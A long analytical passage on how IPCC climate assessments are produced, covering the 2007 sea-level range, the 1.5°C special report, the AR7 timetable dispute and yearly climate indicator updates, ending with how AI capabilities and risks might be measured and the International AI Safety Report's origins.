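The error protocol covers mistakes like the glacier paragraph, but the sea-level range has never counted as an error because the report stated what the range left out.

Sea level rises as seawater warms and expands, as mountain glaciers melt, and as the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica lose ice. The ice sheets lose ice when their surface melts and when their glaciers flow into the sea. The flow can speed up if the floating ice shelves that hold the glaciers back break apart. In 2007 scientists could calculate surface melting fairly well, but not changes in flow.

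Working Group I projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, compared with 1980–1999. It labelled this a "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow" and assumed that ice would keep flowing at the rate observed in recent years. Elsewhere in the summary, it wrote that the upper figures would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher if the flow increased in step with temperature, and that it could not rule out a larger rise. A reader who took only the numbers from the table would have missed these caveats.

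In 2001 the IPCC judged it very unlikely that rapid changes in the ice sheets would speed up sea-level rise this century. Researchers then saw glaciers accelerating in West Antarctica, the Antarctic Peninsula and Greenland, and the IPCC (2007) acknowledged that this raised the possibility again. No existing model could reproduce the acceleration. *Antarctica and the IPCC*, a 2007 editorial, called the decision to leave ice flow out of the uncertainty estimate a painful message.

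*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) describes three other options the writing team had. The team could have used the models anyway, with warnings, published several rough estimates side by side, or presented its range as a probable minimum. It decided against the rough estimates partly because the research was new and had not been peer reviewed. Some of the methods and findings had reached the team, but the papers missed the deadline. The preference for peer-reviewed sources therefore helped keep a serious danger out of the sea-level range, although the same preference, if followed, would have kept the 2035 date out of another volume.

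O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, used interviews and IPCC documents to find out why the 2007 report gave no projection for West Antarctica, although the previous report had given a highly uncertain long-term one. They concluded that new observations were the main reason, but that changes to the IPCC's writing teams and chapter organisation had also made the uncertainty harder to handle. None of their interviewees mentioned pressure to reach a consensus.

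O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that the report's authors could have published the range of possible figures and made clear that they disagreed. Working Group I had done this for climate sensitivity, the amount the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Judith Curry, a climate scientist who often criticises the IPCC, takes a similar view. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), she found no misconduct in the affair but wanted the full range of plausible outcomes, including back-of-the-envelope estimates, and a clear account of what had changed since 2001. This was probably a good idea, since both a critic of the panel and scholars who think it too timid support it.

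Several of the 2007 authors said in interviews that they had made the best judgement the evidence allowed. That is a fair defence of leaving a number out of the table, but it does not explain why they included such a definite range without calling it a minimum.

Later assessments included faster ice flow. In 2013 the IPCC projected a rise of 26 to 82 centimetres for the last two decades of the century, depending on emissions. In 2021 its main projections for 2100 ranged from 28 centimetres to 1.01 metres, and it said it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres with very high emissions. The baselines and emissions scenarios differ, so these ranges are not exactly comparable with the 2007 range, but the top figure has clearly risen a lot.

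Projected sea-level rise has not increased as much as some critics of the 2007 range expected. According to the journalist Glenn Scherer, studies that included melting ice sheets were projecting a rise of 2.4 to 6.2 feet (about 0.7 to 1.9 metres) by 2100 as of 2009. Most of the 2021 range is below those projections or near their lower end. The 2007 report would have been more useful to readers if it had included the early estimates as possibilities, but not if it had adopted them as forecasts.

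### Whether assessments lean towards caution

Brysse and colleagues think the sea-level range is part of a pattern they call "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists value restraint, and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Outside critics also push scientists toward restraint. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said it would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

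Their main evidence is a comparison of old projections with later measurements. In 2001 the IPCC projected that seas would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but they rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than the models had predicted. IPCC projections left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were more severe than those in the reports.

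Some evidence points the other way, including some that Brysse and colleagues report themselves. The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, predicted more warming than followed, and its later temperature projections were about right. The panel's 2007 statements on hurricanes were somewhat more forceful than those of a group of ten specialists three years later. In *A Tip from an IPCC Insider*, Roger Pielke writes that IPCC authors more recently made a false claim that scientists had detected an increase in the share of strong tropical cyclones and traced it to human-caused warming. He says the claim passed review and reached the summary of the latest Synthesis Report, which combines the three working groups' findings. Pielke has criticized the panel for years, but his charge is specific, and if he is right, the panel overstated the evidence in this case.

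The glacier paragraph is also hard to reconcile with a general rule, because Working Group II demanded almost no evidence for a very dramatic claim. The InterAcademy Council found that the group had expressed high confidence in other statements with little evidence behind them, and cited the Dutch agency's finding that the group's summary stressed harmful effects more than the full report did. Brysse and colleagues rest their case mainly on Working Group I, and their thesis seems to me to fit that group's treatment of ice much better than it fits the IPCC as a whole.

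Projections that later turn out too low could result from a report's cut-off date as well as from caution. When a problem is getting worse faster than expected, a report will tend to understate it because the most worrying research arrives too late to include, as with the ice-flow papers that missed the 2007 deadline. Comparing projections with what happened afterwards therefore cannot separate the two causes. A better test would compare each projection with the research available on the cut-off date, including the reassuring findings as well as the frightening ones.

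## The 1.5°C report and the dispute over the next climate assessment's timetable

The IPCC can work much faster than it did on the 2021 volume. Besides its large assessments, it writes special reports, which are single volumes on one question. Its Special Report on Global Warming of 1.5°C came out in October 2018, 26 months after the meeting that drafted its outline, whereas the 2021 volume took 51 months. The 2018 report still went through every stage of review.

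At the Paris climate conference in December 2015, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Small island states had fought for the lower figure, but nobody knew much about what it would take to meet it or how much damage it would prevent. The conference therefore invited the IPCC to report on these questions in 2018, when governments planned to take a first look at their collective progress.

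The dates of the request and the outline come from Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* and the IPCC's *Preface* to the report. The review dates and the number of comments in each round come from the IPCC.

| Step | Date | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Paris conference invites the IPCC to report | December 2015 | |
| IPCC accepts, in Nairobi | April 2016 | |
| Scoping meeting in Geneva | August 2016 | |
| Governments approve the outline, in Bangkok | October 2016 | |
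| Expert review of the first draft | 31 July–24 September 2017 | 12,895 |
| Last day for authors to cite newly submitted papers | 1 November 2017 | |
| Expert and government review of the second draft | 8 January–25 February 2018 | 25,476 |
| Cut-off date: journals must have accepted the papers | 15 May 2018 | |
| Government review of the final draft | 4 June–29 July 2018 | 3,630 |
| Line-by-line approval in Incheon, South Korea | 1–6 October 2018 | |
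| Publication | 8 October 2018 | |

### Where the IPCC saved time

Reviewers had almost as long as usual. The first round lasted eight weeks and the second lasted seven, one week less than normal. Governments then had eight weeks with the final draft. The authors lost far more time than the reviewers, with about three and a half months between the first and second reviews and just over three months between the second review and the government round. For the 2021 volume, those gaps were more than eight months and about eleven months.

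They could manage this partly because the report was smaller, with five chapters. It cited about 6,000 references, less than half as many as the 2021 volume. It also had a fixed deadline, and governments had asked for it, so they had little reason to argue for long about whether they wanted it.

The team was smaller too. Governments and observer organisations nominated 541 experts, and the IPCC chose 74 to write the report and 17 to serve as review editors. Together they are the 91 authors usually cited. They came from 40 countries according to IISD's *IPCC Special Report*, although Carbon Brief counts 44 nationalities. Another 133 contributing authors supplied text, graphs or data at the chapter teams' request.

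According to the IPCC, those 74 people received 42,001 comments from 796 experts and 65 governments. This is about 570 comments per drafter, compared with nearly 400 for the 2021 volume, and they had much less time to answer them. A narrow question evidently does not limit the number of comments when governments care about the answer. More governments commented on this report than on the 2021 volume, which was several times as long.

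The IPCC also kept its review editors. The forms they signed, which the IPCC (2019) published, date from late September 2018, about a week before the approval meeting. Three of the editors, Andreas Fischlin, Ismail Elgizouli and Xuejie Gao, certified that the authors had given "appropriate consideration" to all the issues within the scope of their work. That wording is close to a stock phrase. It shows that the editors took responsibility for the check, but not how many replies they read.

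Government approval took six days, one more than planned. Climate Home News' *37 things you need to know about 1.5C global warming* describes a tense meeting in which delegates haggled with scientists over a 33-page summary. Skipping this stage would have saved very little time, both then and in 2021.

So the IPCC can roughly halve the time it takes if the authors work harder and the question is narrow. It is less clear that it can keep doing so, because special reports draw on the same small staff, and often the same scientists, as the main assessments, and can delay them. The IPCC produced three special reports in its sixth cycle, which took seven years. In its documents, it attributes that length to the unprecedented number of reports and the pandemic.

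Special reports are not always fast either. The IPCC is writing only one in the current cycle, on cities. Governments agreed on its outline in the summer of 2024. The IPCC scheduled expert review for October 2025 and publication for March 2027, more than two and a half years after the outline.

### Research written to order

When the Paris conference made its request, the IPCC had little research on 1.5°C to assess. In its 2014 volume on cutting emissions, it had noted that only a limited number of studies explored how to bring warming back below 1.5°C by 2100. Most climate modellers had compared 2°C with much hotter futures, because governments had been discussing 2°C for years, and few had studied how 1.5°C would differ from 2°C.

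The request changed what scientists worked on. Modelling groups ran new experiments comparing worlds 1.5°C and 2°C warmer, and journals put together special issues. According to ResilienceLinks' *Special Report*, most of the roughly 6,000 publications behind the report had appeared in the previous few years. Ninety scenarios that kept warming to 1.5°C by 2100 were eventually available for the chapter on emissions, though most of them temporarily exceeded that level first.

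The IPCC got other people to do new research by announcing a question and a deadline, which is an unusual way for an assessment to work. Any panel with enough prestige could presumably do the same, though it helps a lot if researchers already have the tools, as climate modellers did, and two years to use them.

Much of the new work was still in journal peer review while the authors were drafting the report, so the IPCC set two deadlines. Authors could cite a manuscript if it had been submitted to a journal by 1 November 2017, and reviewers of the second draft could ask to see it. If the journal had not accepted the paper by 15 May 2018, the authors had to remove the citation and any statement that depended on it.

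The arrangement let expert reviewers see evidence that would otherwise have arrived too late. For example, *Nature Climate Change* published a set of 1.5°C scenarios from six modelling teams on 5 March 2018, a week after the second review closed. But journals often ask for revisions before they accept a paper, so a result could change after outside experts had finished reviewing the chapter that relied on it. The chapter's authors had a few weeks between the cut-off date and the final draft to catch such changes.

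Authors may also be too kind to papers they know well. Joeri Rogelj, who led the study of the six teams' scenarios, was a coordinating lead author of the chapter that used them. The field was so new that the IPCC could hardly have found experts on 1.5°C scenarios who had not produced any. Still, a reviewer from outside the small group of modellers would have been especially valuable for that chapter.

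The hurried work has held up fairly well. One of the report's most important numbers was the remaining carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit with an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. The report used quite recent research to estimate the budget at 580 billion tonnes from the start of 2018, considerably more than earlier IPCC work implied. Working Group I recalculated it for the 2021 volume and got 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020. The world emitted a little over 80 billion tonnes in between, so the two estimates nearly match.

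The 1.5°C report was less accurate about when warming would reach that level. It gave a range of 2030 to 2052 at the current rate of warming. In 2021 the IPCC's central estimate was the early 2030s, inside that range but about ten years before its midpoint. Some of the difference came from a revised estimate of how much the world had already warmed. More reviewing in 2018 would probably not have produced that revision.

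### Use by governments, and the refusal to welcome it

The report's best-known finding was that limiting warming to about 1.5°C would require cutting global carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reaching net zero around 2050. The UN Foundation, which supports the UN's work, claims in *Inside the IPCC* that the report "permanently changed the global conversation on climate change". That is a supporter's view and hard to test, but some of the report's effects are easy to trace.

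In April 2018 the British government announced that it would ask its official climate advisers to reconsider the country's emissions target once the report was out, and it did so a week after publication. The advisers recommended net zero by 2050, and in June 2019 Parliament made that the legal target, replacing an 80% cut. Net zero already had supporters in Britain, so the report was not the only cause, but ministers had planned their decision around its publication date. In 2021 governments at the Glasgow climate conference put the 45% figure and net zero "around mid-century" in their joint decision. The report's effect on emissions is harder to see, because the world emitted more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2024 than in 2018.

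The report met more resistance at the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, in December 2018. Most countries wanted the conference to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would only agree to "note" it, and since such decisions need consensus, the conference dropped the paragraph. After a week of complaints, governments settled on a text that welcomed the report's "timely completion", but not its findings, and invited countries to use it.

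This somewhat weakens the argument that line-by-line approval commits governments to the science. All four objectors belong to the IPCC, whose members had approved the summary by consensus two months earlier. The United States said at the time that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. But the objectors in Katowice disputed a verb and did not reopen the findings. Approval can perhaps achieve no more than that with a government that dislikes the conclusion.

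### Why 2028 matters for the next assessment

The Paris conference asked for one report by a set year and received it. Since January 2024, governments have argued over whether the whole Seventh Assessment Report should also be due by a set year. It again has three main volumes, covering the physical science (Working Group I), the effects of climate change (Working Group II) and ways to cut emissions (Working Group III).

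The year at issue is 2028, when the UN's second global stocktake ends. The stocktake, held every five years under the Paris Agreement, is a review of countries' progress towards the agreement's goals, and it informs their next climate pledges. Officials began gathering information for it in November 2026, a technical assessment runs from June 2027 to June 2028, and ministers draw political conclusions at a conference in November 2028.

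Part of the difficulty is that the stocktake happens every five years, while recent IPCC cycles have taken six or seven. Governments noticed the mismatch in 2017. According to Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, they considered shortening the cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping seven years and writing special reports for each stocktake. The task group that studied these options ended in deadlock. India has since pointed out that even if the reports are ready for 2028, those of the following cycle will not be ready for the third stocktake in 2033. This is a good argument for finding a permanent solution, but it does little to justify missing the 2028 stocktake as well.

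Dozens of countries want all three volumes in 2028. They include European states, many small islands such as Vanuatu and the Cook Islands, and some of the poorest countries, such as Bangladesh and Nepal. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's report from inside the meeting, *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026), records the Netherlands' view that later delivery would "significantly lower the policy relevance" of the assessment.

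Supporters of the 2028 date can point to the first stocktake, which ended in 2023. Bill Hare, head of the research institute Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief for its *Q&A* on the standoff that IPCC scientists took part in the stocktake's workshops and pushed back when countries disputed how far their pledges fell short. He fears that "so-called science" from other sources will fill the gap if the IPCC has nothing new to offer. Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, is less worried, because governments also used UN Environment Programme and International Energy Agency reports in the first stocktake and could do so again.

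Reports published in 2028 might arrive too late to have much influence anyway. Matti Goldberg, a former UN climate official now at the Woodwell Climate Research Center, thinks that countries need them at the information stage, which has already begun. Otherwise some will complain that they have too little time to absorb such a big report. A first volume published in May 2028 would arrive just in time for the technical assessment, but the other two could only inform the political phase.

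### The case for taking longer

India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kenya have been the most vocal supporters of finishing the second and third volumes in 2029. Their main reason is that poorer countries need more time to take part. A small environment ministry may have one or two people to read thousands of pages. If it receives drafts of two volumes together or in close succession, they may not comment on either.

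Only 47 governments sent comments on the 2021 volume, which gives this argument some weight. But the IPCC had already tried to address it. In *Improving inclusivity in AR7* (2024), the panel said that every expert and government review would last at least eight weeks, and that reviews affecting governments would overlap for only three weeks in all, down from 14 in the original plan for the previous cycle. The scientists in charge also defended the overlaps, saying they were intentional because they let experts read two related drafts side by side.

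The objectors' second reason is that a later cut-off date would let in more research by scientists in poorer countries, who often take longer to get papers into journals. Patricia Nying'uro, Kenya's IPCC representative, said the schedule did not give developing countries enough time to do research and publish it.

The problem she describes is real, as the almost entirely English references in the 2021 volume suggest. But a study can easily take three years from funding to publication, and the slowest proposed timetable would delay the third volume by only ten months compared with one of the 2028 options. The delay would let the volume include some papers already under review, but would do little for unfunded research. Access to journals and paid assistants for authors in poorer countries, which the IPCC also listed in 2024, would probably help more.

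Objectors also say the IPCC's job is broader than supplying the stocktake. Saudi Arabia called it "improper" to compress the cycle to meet outside deadlines. The IPCC's own rules at least mildly support the opposite view, since the panel is meant to coordinate its sessions with related international meetings where possible. The 1.5°C report was also written to an outside deadline, which does not seem to have harmed its science much.

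The two camps also disagree about whether the 2028 schedule is rushed. Luxembourg argued that the fair comparison was with the Fifth Assessment Report, because the pandemic had delayed the sixth. For the fifth, governments agreed the timetable in October 2009 and Working Group I finished in September 2013, almost four years later. This time they agreed the outlines at the start of March 2025, and Working Group I is due to finish in May 2028, a little over three years later. The schedule is therefore tighter than Luxembourg implied. Saint Kitts and Nevis made a better argument, which was that authors have fewer special reports to write this time.

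Neither side proposes to drop a stage of review. The IPCC's *WGI Implementation plan* (2025) has the usual three rounds: experts review the first draft from August to October 2026, experts and governments review the second in May and June 2027, and governments review the final draft over the following winter. The IPCC's *WGII Implementation Plan* (2025) puts the equivalent rounds for the second volume a few weeks later, so its second-draft review begins on the day Working Group I's ends. Officials would have to start a second set of comments as soon as they finished the first, which Kenya and Saudi Arabia want to avoid.

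Some supporters of 2028 think the talk of fairness is an excuse. France complained of "attempts to arbitrarily slow down and postpone" the reports, and Yao Zhe of Greenpeace East Asia noted that the objectors resemble the countries that slow down UN talks on cutting emissions. De Pryck thinks there is clearly obstruction but that some of the comments on inclusion are legitimate, which seems right. An oil exporter has obvious reasons to want a report on cutting emissions to come out after the meeting that could use it. Tanzania, Zimbabwe and Chad have much less of that motive, and they have also raised the question of capacity. But many small and poor countries face the same burden and still want the reports in 2028.

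### Seven meetings without a timetable

The IPCC decides by consensus, so a few governments can block a timetable that most others support. At the first meeting, in Istanbul in January 2024, governments agreed that the final Synthesis Report would come out in 2029 but set no dates for the three volumes. Most wanted the volumes out in 2028. One participant told Carbon Brief for its *IPCC* article that the resistance came mostly from Saudi Arabia, China and India.

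In Sofia that summer, governments put off the decision to their next meeting. That meeting, in Hangzhou, overran by more than 30 hours, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)* (2025). Governments approved the outlines of all three volumes there and let the IPCC start recruiting authors, who had to volunteer without knowing when their work would end. In Lima in October 2025, the scientists leading the volumes offered a compromise, which also failed. It would have lengthened the reviews and moved approval of the second volume to July 2028 and the third to September.

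In Bangkok in March 2026, the two camps could not agree even on how to continue the discussion. The timetable was not on the provisional agenda, so some countries with little money had stayed away. India, Saudi Arabia and others insisted on adding it. When an IPCC vice-chair proposed a task group to work on the problem between meetings, India, China, Brazil and Kenya supported him, but Belgium, Chile, Panama and others who wanted the faster timetable refused. India and its allies then rejected a version without the task group. IPCC chair Jim Skea closed the item without a decision.

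Governments moved slightly closer to agreement in Addis Ababa in October 2026, reducing seven proposals to four. Bomzan lists the four for Third World Network, a campaign group sympathetic to those who want a slower timetable.

| Option | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
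| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The four options hardly differ on the timing of the physical science volume. The disagreement is mainly over the other two volumes, especially the one on cutting emissions, which would come too late for the stocktake under options 2 and 3. Skea's paper for the meeting had warned that a longer schedule risked losing authors and leaving the literature out of date, but Russia thought these risks minimal and called option 3 ideal.

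Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa session reports that Skea suspended the meeting on its last evening without a timetable or a budget, and called this a "profound disappointment". The budget had become part of the timetable dispute because paying for particular meetings in 2027 would favour one timetable over another. Without a budget, the IPCC could not have spent its existing funds on staff or authors' meetings after December. It was already short of funds, having spent more than it received in both 2024 and 2025.

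The meeting resumed online in early December, with governments trying to settle a dispute about the inclusion of poorer countries. More than 30 African countries had warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard for them to take part. A negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten African countries managed to join, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the resumed session.

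Early on 4 December, governments agreed a partial budget for 2027 and again put off deciding the timetable, this time until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. The IPCC announced that it could continue work on all its planned reports. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs Working Group I, called that announcement "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would go on under very difficult conditions. Skea had said earlier in the year that all three volumes could be ready in 2028 only if governments chose a timetable by the end of 2026. They have now missed that deadline, although nobody has formally ruled out 2028. Under the existing plan, experts and governments are due to start reviewing Working Group I's second draft on 3 May 2027, about six weeks after the Singapore meeting.

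## Yearly climate updates between the large reports

The numbers in the IPCC's last assessment are going out of date while governments argue about the date of the next one. The 2021 volume on the physical science used temperatures up to 2020, and its successor will come out in 2028 at the earliest. Even the special report on 1.5°C took more than two years. In 2023 a group of climate scientists began recalculating some of the 2021 volume's main numbers every year, using new data and, as far as possible, the IPCC's methods.

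They publish the results in the journal *Earth System Science Data*. The first edition, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2022* (Forster, Smith and colleagues, 2023), came out on 8 June 2023. The fourth, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), came out on 11 June 2026, a little over five months after the end of 2025.

### What the updates cover and who writes them

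The 2026 edition has twelve sets of indicators. Some cover causes of climate change, such as greenhouse gas emissions and concentrations in the air, and others cover its results, including surface temperature, sea level, rainfall over land and the number of marine heatwave days. The edition also estimates how much of the warming people have caused and how much more carbon dioxide they can emit before warming passes various limits.

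Some of these numbers are more recent than others. The temperature data run to the end of 2025, but the figures for total greenhouse gas emissions stop at 2024 because 2025 data for methane and the other gases were not yet available. One of the three datasets on extreme heat over land ends in 2018.

The article has 73 authors, from 56 institutions in 17 countries, according to EU Reporter. Many of them also wrote for the IPCC, including Valérie Masson-Delmotte and Panmao Zhai, who led Working Group I when it produced the 2021 volume. Small teams do most of the work, and only four people wrote the part on the carbon budget. The project began without funding, but the European Union's Copernicus Climate Change Service has paid for it since 2026.

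### Open review in seven weeks

*Earth System Science Data* puts a manuscript online before review and then posts the referees' reports and the authors' replies beside it. Anyone can read these and comment during the review, whereas the IPCC publishes its review comments only afterwards.

The journal received the 2026 manuscript on 14 April and posted it on 23 April. Three referees submitted signed reports between 17 and 28 May. The authors replied on 2 June, and the journal accepted the revised article the same day. By comparison, Working Group I took 27 months to get its 2021 volume from the first expert review to publication.

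The referees for *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) wrote friendly reports, posted on the journal's discussion page, and mostly asked for clearer explanations. Matthew Jones asked how the authors defined a marine heatwave, and they rewrote the passage. He also warned that a newer database would roughly double estimated fire emissions of some gases, and the authors added a note about this. He and John Dunne objected to a long table on threats to climate observations, so the authors cut it to the observations their indicators use.

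The authors mostly put off questions that needed new research. When Dunne asked why two records of extreme heat had diverged since about 2012, they replied that the answer was outside the paper's scope. Matthew Jones saw little need to examine the section on human-caused warming, since it contained no new methods. Skipping established methods saves time and is reasonable if the IPCC's methods are sound, but it means that referees mainly check what has changed since last year. The referees also missed a small sign of haste, a promise still in the published article to add a dataset "in the revision of this paper".

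*Response to referee comments and public comments* (2025), from the previous year's review, suggests that one referee had reposted his review of the 2024 edition, because he criticised sentences that were no longer there. A second referee gave the wrong year's title and thought the paper acceptable almost as it stood. The most searching comments came from Gareth Jones and Richard Allan, climate scientists whom the journal had not appointed. Both questioned a statement that 2024 was "likely" more than 1.5°C warmer than the late nineteenth century. In IPCC language, "likely" means a chance of at least 66%, but the best estimate was 1.52°C, give or take 0.13°C. The wording was changed to "more likely than not", which means a chance above 50%.

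Open review caught an overstatement within weeks because two well-qualified people volunteered comments, but in 2026 the only outside comments came from the three referees.

### The shrinking carbon budget

The remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C is one of the numbers that change most between editions. In 2021 the IPCC estimated the budget for an even chance of staying below that level at 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020. Forster and colleagues put the same budget at 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026.

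The calculation starts with 1.5°C and subtracts the 1.24°C of warming that people had caused, on average, over 2016–2025, and another 0.10°C for future warming from causes other than carbon dioxide. This leaves 0.16°C. Each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so 0.16°C allows roughly 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of the decade. People had already emitted 213 billion of those by the end of 2025. Subtracting that and another 7 billion for effects such as thawing permafrost leaves about 140 billion tonnes, slightly more than the published 130 billion because the figures here are rounded.

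The table compares the budgets in billions of tonnes. The 2023 figure comes from Newswise's *Human-induced warming averaged 1.14°C over the last decade*, and the 2024 figures come from a *Book review* of that year's edition. The emissions in the 2023 row assume about 40 billion tonnes a year. The last column is the fall in the budget since the IPCC's estimate, minus emissions.

| Published | Counted from | Budget left | Emitted since start of 2020 | Fall from other causes |
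|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (IPCC) | January 2020 | 500 | | |
| 2023 | January 2023 | about 250 | about 120 | about 130 |
| 2024 | January 2024 | 200 | about 160 | about 140 |
| 2025 | January 2025 | 130 | about 200 | about 170 |
| 2026 | January 2026 | 130 | about 250 | about 120 |

Emissions account for about two-thirds of the total fall of 370 billion tonnes. Changes of method account for around 110 billion. Nearly all of that comes from newer models, which give more weight to the cooling effect of air pollution. Some of the tiny particles in polluted air reflect sunlight, so as countries clean up their air they lose that cooling and have less room for carbon dioxide. The authors attribute a few tens of billions more to recent warming, which was faster than expected. (The parts are rounded and add up to slightly more than the total.)

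Comparing only the headline budgets can mislead, because they change with revised estimates as well as with emissions. The budget halved between 2021 and 2023, but emissions explain only about half of that fall. It did not fall at all between the 2025 and 2026 editions, although the world emitted about 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. When Matthew Jones asked why the budget had changed less than expected, the authors pointed to a new version of a temperature dataset, which had slightly lowered its estimate of past warming. A revision of just 0.01°C changes the budget by about 22 billion tonnes, or half a year's emissions.

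The budget is also very uncertain. For a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C it is 80 billion tonnes, and for a one-in-three chance it is 210 billion. Faster or slower cuts in other pollutants could raise or lower it by around 200 billion tonnes, more than the central estimate itself. Yearly updates keep the estimate current but do little to narrow that range.

The yearly updates also apply their new data and methods to the old period, to separate real changes from changes of method. Calculated this way in the 2026 edition, greenhouse gas emissions rose from an average of 53.5 billion tonnes a year in 2010–2019 to 54.6 billion in 2015–2024, counting other gases by their warming effect. The IPCC's original estimate for 2010–2019 was 55.9 billion, so comparing the new figure with that one would wrongly show a fall. The estimated pace of human-caused warming has gone up from 0.2°C a decade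 in the IPCC's report to 0.27°C, but nearly all of that increase comes from rounding and revised methods, since the new method gives 0.26°C for the IPCC's own decade.

### Why the updates are quick, and what they leave out

The yearly update is quick because Forster and colleagues don't have to agree an outline with governments, recruit a new team or search the whole literature. They already have the code and most of the text from the year before, and no government has to approve the wording. Other people collect the data, in more than 40 global datasets. The speed therefore depends on continued funding for satellites, ocean floats and weather stations, and Forster and colleagues warn that cuts threaten several of them.

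It also depends on leaving the difficult arguments to the IPCC. The Earth now gains heat about 40% faster than in the IPCC's 2021 estimate, a larger increase than expected. The yearly update lists possible reasons, including measurement errors, changes in clouds and a climate that is more sensitive to greenhouse gases than scientists thought, but does not try to decide between them. These would have very different consequences, and a full assessment would have to weigh the evidence for each.

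Gareth Jones raised a similar problem in 2025. The authors use three methods to estimate how much warming people have caused, and are reassured that the results roughly agree. Jones argued that this agreement was less informative than it looked, because all three methods fit their results to global average temperatures. The authors defended the methods in some detail but said that the next IPCC report or a separate paper should reassess them. If Jones is right, the update each June will have the same weakness until someone reassesses the methods.

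Keeping a method fixed also requires judgement, because datasets and models improve. One referee asked, "what if one person's 'methodological improvement' is another person's wayward foray?" The authors conceded that they used some judgement, but said their changes had so far had very small effects. That is hard to reconcile with the carbon budget, where new models cut the IPCC's original figure by about a fifth. Robin Lamboll led both the 2023 study behind much of that revision and the carbon-budget part of the yearly updates. He may well be right about the models, but no panel had weighed his study against the alternatives, as an IPCC chapter team would have tried to do.

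Jones also complained that labels such as "WGIII update" made the work look like an official IPCC product. The authors disagreed, and the 2026 edition still uses that label. He has a point about the name, but the numbers are useful because of their link to the IPCC. UNFCCC's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024*, a note on the UN climate convention's website, stresses that readers can trace the numbers back to the latest IPCC assessment. According to the authors, the outline of the next IPCC report also includes an assessment of yearly indicators.

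None of this commits governments to anything, and they can ignore a journal article much more easily than a summary they approved. If the series keeps to its June schedule, delegates at the 2028 stocktake will have recent figures for warming and the carbon budget even if the IPCC is late. They will still lack a new assessment of how to cut emissions or protect people from the effects of climate change, the subjects of the two volumes governments are fighting over.

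### Two other yearly reports

The Global Carbon Budget, produced by an international network of scientists called the Global Carbon Project, is narrower and even faster. It estimates how much carbon dioxide people emit each year and how much of it the air, land and oceans take up. It also publishes a projection of each year's emissions before the year is over, which can be corrected later. Forster's team relies on it for carbon dioxide data.

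The UN Environment Programme's Emissions Gap Report compares the emissions that countries' pledges and policies would produce with the cuts needed to meet the Paris temperature goals. It comes out shortly before the yearly climate conference, in time for negotiators to use it. Updating it takes more than rerunning a calculation, because it requires judging what governments' promises mean and whether existing policies will work. A member of the public who commented on the 2025 indicators urged particular care because the Emissions Gap Report uses the indicators' data series.

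### What AI could measure every year

Some facts about AI would suit this kind of update. Researchers already estimate how much computing power developers use to train their largest models, how many specialised chips manufacturers sell, how much electricity data centres use and what it costs to run a model. A small team could update such figures every few months using a published method. The Key Updates to the International AI Safety Report describe new developments instead of recalculating a fixed set of numbers.

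Measuring what AI systems can do is harder. Scores on standard tests can be tracked over time, as temperatures are, but a test stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, and researchers then have to replace it. Developers can also train models to do well on a well-known test, and they may report results obtained with different tools or numbers of attempts. The climate scientists' practice of recalculating the old period would help when a test is replaced. Testers could run older models on each new test, so that readers could tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or an easier test. They would need to do this before companies withdraw the older models.

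Many of the risks that governments ask about have no agreed measure to update. Experts have no standard unit for how well safeguards prevent misuse, or for how likely a model is to deceive the people supervising it. Counts of AI incidents depend heavily on who reports them and what they consider an incident, so a rising count could mean more harm or just better reporting. AI companies also own much of the relevant data, whereas anyone can download most temperature records. A yearly AI index made only from what is easy to count would probably contain a lot about chips and test scores and very little about whether the systems are safe.

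## How the International AI Safety Report is written and reviewed

Deciding whether AI systems are safe takes expert judgement, which a yearly index cannot supply. About 30 governments have looked to the International AI Safety Report for that judgement. The report takes much less time to produce than an IPCC report, partly because it has to satisfy fewer people before publication.

### From the Bletchley summit to the second edition

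Britain announced the project on 2 November 2023, while hosting the Bletchley summit. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the countries present had agreed to support an "independent and inclusive" report on the most advanced AI. The government commissioned Bengio to chair it and offered to run its secretariat. The report was due before the next summit, which South Korea hosted about six months later.

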